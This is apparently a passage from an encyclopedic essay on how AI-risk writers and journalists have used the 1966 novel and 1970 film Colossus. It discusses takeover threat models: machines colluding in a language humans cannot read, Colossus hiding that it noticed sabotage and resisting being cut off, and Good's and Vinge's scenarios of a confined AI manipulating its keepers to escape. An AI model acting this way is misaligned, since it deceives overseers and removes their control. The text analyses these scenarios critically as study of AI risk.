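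Outlaw (2026), in *4 Cult Sci-Fi Movies from the '70s That Actually Need a Remake Today*, thinks somebody should remake *Colossus* "ASAP" because AI is changing so fast. In Outlaw's view, the machines would have to look different, but the story could stay the same. The article appeared at the end of August and mentions no remake in progress.

Nobody who worked on the project appears to have said publicly why it stopped. Rothenberg came closest in Nineteen Questions' *Jason Rothenberg* (2015), a career interview in which he described fifteen years of constant work on huge films, none of which got made. He still thought some of the scripts were good, but "for one reason or another they just don't happen". Those years must include his work on *Colossus*, but he was speaking generally and didn't say whether the trouble was the script, the budget, the star or the studio. His account does suggest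 that the remake's fate was ordinary and may not need a special explanation, since a writer could make a good living in Hollywood from films that were never shot.

Eric Braeden, who played Forbin in the 1970 film, would rather Universal re-released it than remade it. When Weiss asked what he would like to see in a remake, he demanded instead that the studio put the original back in cinemas "with the appropriate advertising", which it had lacked when it opened in New York. He mainly blames the film's failure on a slump in Hollywood that year, when money was short and people were not going out to see films.

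## How writers on AI risk have used the story

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group, included Jones's novel in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. Later writers have cited the film adaptation as an example of AIs colluding, or of an AI locking people up for the sake of peace. Journalists have mostly used the film to comment on the AI news of the day.

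### Credit for two ideas

The timeline runs from 1863 to 1993 and lists the works that, in Muehlhauser's view, introduced something new. His entry for 1966 credits *Colossus* with the ideas that a military arms race to build superintelligent machines could speed up a machine takeover and that the world is likely to end up with a singleton. "Singleton" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a single decision-maker with effective control of the world.

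Muehlhauser's summary of the plot is slightly wrong. In his version, the two superpowers race to build such a machine, and one of the machines improves itself until it can rule the world. Colossus does grow far beyond its design, but it takes over together with Guardian after the two merge. *Dark Side of All-Powerful AI Predicted in 1966 Science Fiction Novel* (Savino, 2023) describes the merged machine in the book as a "megabrain". In the film, it calls itself Unity, and then World Control when it addresses the public (Sci-fi Interfaces, *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*).

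Even with this correction, the story is an example of a singleton, since one decision-maker ends up in charge. It is a weaker example of an arms race. Rivalry explains why both countries built such a machine, and partly why the Americans left out an off switch, but the Americans don't know they have a rival until Colossus tells them. Neither side wins, and the takeover speeds up when the two governments agree to connect their machines, which is one of the few things they do together.

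Jones's plot also can't show that a singleton is likely, though it can help readers picture one. The same entry quotes a second work from 1966, by Cade, which argues for a similar conclusion. Cade reasoned that any country that paid for a superhuman machine would want its help with major national decisions. Restricting the machine's information would make its advice worse, but giving it everything would mean surrendering control to it. A country led by such a machine would soon dominate the others, so somebody would build one sooner or later, and everyone else would have to do the same or submit. Cade expected this to end in "a single supreme central authority".

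In the comments under the timeline, a reader asked why *The Terminator* was missing, since it is what most people think of when they hear about AI risk. Muehlhauser asked which important new ideas it had contributed. The reader doubted that there were any and said the film mattered because it brought old ideas to a wider public. Muehlhauser replied that this was why he had left it out. *Colossus* is therefore on the list because Muehlhauser thought it came early, and its inclusion is little evidence of how realistic or influential it was. He also said that his reading for the project had turned up no good ideas he hadn't already met elsewhere, so Jones's novel evidently did not shape his own thinking, at least directly.

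Jones may deserve more credit than he gets. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will share intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown and gaining power. Muehlhauser's first fictional example of it is Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which an intelligent computer program spreads from machine to machine, protects itself and gathers resources. Jones's Colossus defended its connections and extended its power eleven years earlier.

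### Collusion and captivity

AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, uses the film to illustrate how hard it is for people to verify whether an AI they have built is doing what they want. Its article *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment?* describes how the film's two AIs collude to take control of nuclear missiles by "rapidly communicating in concepts that are opaque to humans", which prevents their makers from noticing the conspiracy.

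The unreadable language is in the film, but the rest of the description needs adjusting. Both governments have already handed their missiles over to the machines, so the machines don't have to take them. The leaders also see that something is wrong. They cut the link because they can't follow the exchange, and restore it only under attack. A better example of people failing to verify what an AI is doing comes later, when Forbin's colleagues sabotage warheads and Colossus lets them think it hasn't noticed.

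*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) includes the film of *Colossus* in a short passage on hypothetical failures, as a story in which "the AI imprisons humanity to end conflict". The paper classifies failures by the harm they do, how far people intended them, how hard they would have been to prevent, and the stage of the product's life at which they arose. Most of its examples are real, from radiation overdoses by a medical machine to a Microsoft chatbot that produced racist messages within hours.

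They attribute the same goal to VIKI, the computer in the film *I, Robot*, and to the robots in Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette "With Folded Hands". Williamson's robots have orders to serve people and guard them from harm, which they do by interfering in every part of life and lobotomising anyone who resists. His story is a good comparison with *Colossus* because the machines in both follow an instruction that sounded harmless. But Colossus has a narrower task, and can kill people without disobeying its orders.

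Scott and Yampolskiy classify the harm in *Colossus* as mental, emotional, social and cultural. They leave out physical harm, which in their scheme includes death, although they assign it to *The Terminator*. This looks like an oversight, since Colossus destroys a town. Their other judgements are more convincing. They class the failure as partly negligent, meaning that the system's makers could and perhaps should have foreseen it, and trace it partly to the concept stage, which concerns whether anyone should have built the system at all.

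They also consider it very hard to prevent. That is true once Forbin has sealed the doors, but before then he could have prevented most of it by installing an off switch. Hackaday's *Computers of Fiction* (2024), part of a series for engineers and hobbyists, gives this as the film's main lesson: "never make a killer computer without an off switch you can reach".

### In the press

*Every Insufferable AI Guy Should Be Forced To Watch This Classic ‘70s Thriller*, Mark Hill's retrospective on the film for the online magazine Inverse, begins with a line attributed to IBM training material from 1979: a computer can never be held accountable, so it must never make a management decision. Hill applies this to software that helps choose targets for deportations and military strikes, arguing that such programs give the people who carry out their suggestions "a layer of moral deniability". He has no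 interest in the film as a prediction of superintelligence.

Hill thinks that artificial general intelligence, which he describes as computers far smarter and more capable than people, will probably never arrive. He therefore needs only the first half of the story, in which leaders hand over a decision they would rather not make. His point applies even to quite simple software and would hold if no machine ever tried to take power, so people who fear an AI takeover can't cite him in support.

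Keith Roysdon's article for CrimeReads (2 December 2026) is about enthusiasm for AI. He points to a brief shot of a boy wearing a Colossus logo T-shirt in the crowd gathered to hear Colossus announce its rule. Roysdon concludes that the boy is a fan and that somebody must be selling the shirts, and he guesses that AI companies sell some "nifty logo t-shirts" too. He connects the film to a September 2026 warning by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Some executives of large AI companies then called for caution as well.

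The T-shirt is a joke, but it raises the possibility that many people might welcome the takeover, which the writers on AI risk leave out when they cite the film. The film hints at this too. When an official refers to Colossus as "he", the President warns him not to personalise it, because "the next stop is deification". In Jones's second novel, a sect does worship the machine. The theologian Rudolf Otto used the word "numinous" for the awe people feel before something mighty and utterly unlike themselves, and C. S. Lewis pointed out that such awe is different from thinking the thing good. Colossus seems to count on people confusing the two when it predicts that Forbin will come to love it.

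Savino, writing for the conservative website The Daily Signal, is unusual in discussing the novel itself, but he makes the weakest use of it. He compares the speed of Colossus's answers with that of ChatGPT's, but speed proves little, since a pocket calculator is also fast. He also claims, without evidence, that many computer programs "already are self-aware". He is more convincing when he observes that the machines' ultimate goal isn't evil, although their methods are horrible.

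### Elon Musk's Colossus

In September 2024 Elon Musk announced that his AI company, xAI, had switched on Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis for training AI models, after building it in 122 days. TechRadar's *xAI cluster is now the most powerful AI training system* pointed out that the novel and the film have the same name. It said Musk might not have known this, but that a deliberate reference wouldn't be surprising, given his track record.

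Elon Musk shared the whole film on Twitter around the beginning of 2017, as Britt reported in *Is Elon Musk Researching A.I. by Watching Old Sci-Fi Movies?* When a follower asked whether he thought the ending was happy or sad, Musk replied that it was "not the ideal ending".

This shows that Musk knew the film, but not that he named the cluster after it. Similarly, James Cameron clearly knew *Colossus* but may have taken nothing from it. There are other possible explanations for the name. Cardoso Llach (2025), in *The Mississippi Colossus*, writes that historians of computing will quickly think of the codebreaking machine from the Second World War. "Colossus" is also an ordinary word for something enormous, and Musk was boasting about the cluster's size. Peddie, in *xAI supercomputer lights up*, presents the cluster as reality catching up with Jones's novel, but he connects the two only by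 theme and name. Neither Musk nor xAI seems to have explained the choice in public, so the reference is plausible but undocumented.

### The objection from fictional evidence

AISafety.info ends its list of stories with a warning against "generalizing from fictional evidence", which means treating a made-up story as if it showed what would really happen. Forbin's programmers fail to outwit their machine and the boy in *WarGames* succeeds with his, but neither outcome is evidence of whether such a trick would work on a real system, because the writers chose both endings.

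Films are also a skewed sample of dangerous AI scenarios. AISafety.info points out that some would make dull viewing, so few people film them. Someone who learned about AI risk from films would expect a machine to announce itself in a broadcast, and might not worry about one that never did anything dramatic.

Most of the complaints are about *The Terminator*. According to AISafety.info, many people in the field dislike the comparison because they worry about amoral machines, whereas audiences see Skynet as malicious, and because they think killer robots in human form are unlikely. Others, including the journalist Matt Yglesias, have defended the comparison. They say that Skynet attacks people because they threaten its goals and fights back when they try to disable it, and that competition makes a system like Skynet hard to avoid.

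Neither complaint applies to *Colossus*, which has no androids and whose machine has no malice. It also has everything the defenders like about *The Terminator*. On these grounds it is the better film for explaining AI risk. Its main disadvantage is that far fewer people have seen it.

The film also raises a harder question than Skynet does, because Colossus prevents war. Britt compares it with "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's book *I, Robot*, in which machines quietly take charge of the world. One character calls this horrible, and another answers that it may be wonderful. Anyone who calls the ending of *Colossus* a catastrophe has to say what people lose when a machine keeps the peace for them, and why that loss matters enough.

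The usual reply to the objection is that a story can illustrate an argument without proving it. AISafety.info asks readers to take its examples as "illustrations rather than arguments", and this seems right. Colossus's broadcast makes it easy to picture a machine that causes a disaster by doing its job, which is otherwise hard to imagine. A story can also show that a series of events is coherent, though this is much less useful than showing that it is likely. One way to tell whether a writer has used the film only in these ways is to remove it and see what remains. Muehlhauser would still have Cade's argument and Hill would still have the targeting software, but Savino would have very little.

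### What depends on the missiles

Several steps in the story match arguments people make about AI today. Some of these steps work only because both governments put computers in charge of their nuclear weapons at the start.

| Step in the story | Related argument about AI | Does it need the missiles? |
|---|---|---|
| Two rival governments each build a machine | Competition pushes countries to build powerful AI and rely on it | No |
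| Colossus grows about 200-fold | An intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines | No |
| The machines use a language nobody can read | AIs could collude in ways that people can't check | No |
| Colossus resists being cut off or disarmed | Instrumental convergence | Not to want this, but to succeed |
| The merged machine rules the world | A singleton | Yes |

Some rows match less closely than others. The mathematician I. J. Good, whom Muehlhauser quotes, suggested in 1959 that people could have a good enough machine design an even better one, and that this would lead to an "explosion". The film never explains how Colossus grows so quickly, and Colossus designs a successor only near the end, after it has won.

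Colossus is also an awkward example of instrumental convergence, which concerns what machines with very different goals would have in common. One machine with one goal can't demonstrate that, and Colossus's goal is a special case because controlling the weapons and the governments is close to the job it was given. A machine that was built to design medicines but still fought to stay switched on would illustrate the idea much better.

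AISafety.info notes that some people now think AI is less likely to fail by taking instructions too literally, because language models appear to understand what people mean, though others disagree. The film is more useful on this newer dispute, because it illustrates that understanding what people want doesn't by itself make a machine want the same thing. Colossus understands Forbin well enough to discuss his objections and predict how his feelings will change, but it carries on regardless.

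The missiles matter most when the leaders cut the link between Colossus and Guardian. Colossus has no other way to reach Guardian, so without weapons it could not have forced the leaders to restore the link, and the takeover would probably have ended there. The story therefore skips perhaps the hardest question for anyone who expects an AI takeover, which is how a machine that starts with no power over people would get it.

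Other works in Muehlhauser's timeline try to answer this. Good argued in 1970, the year of the film, that being ready to switch off the power would not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed, and eventually imprisoned or executed. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge imagined a confined machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers, and expected it to talk its way out by giving them "helpful advice". Ryan's P-1 breaks into other computers and fakes its own death. A sceptic who doubts that a takeover is possible would have to answer arguments like these rather than *Colossus*.

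The handover is less of a weakness if one reads the story as being about people who give power away. Cade's argument supplies a gradual route to the handover, which the plot lacks. Cade's governments do a little better than their rivals each time they follow the machine's advice and a little worse each time they withhold information from it, so they could end up where Forbin does without ever having decided to. The President in the film hands over everything at once, permanently, in a speech, which makes it easy to reply that no government would be so foolish. Hill concedes that perhaps nobody plans to give Siri the launch codes.
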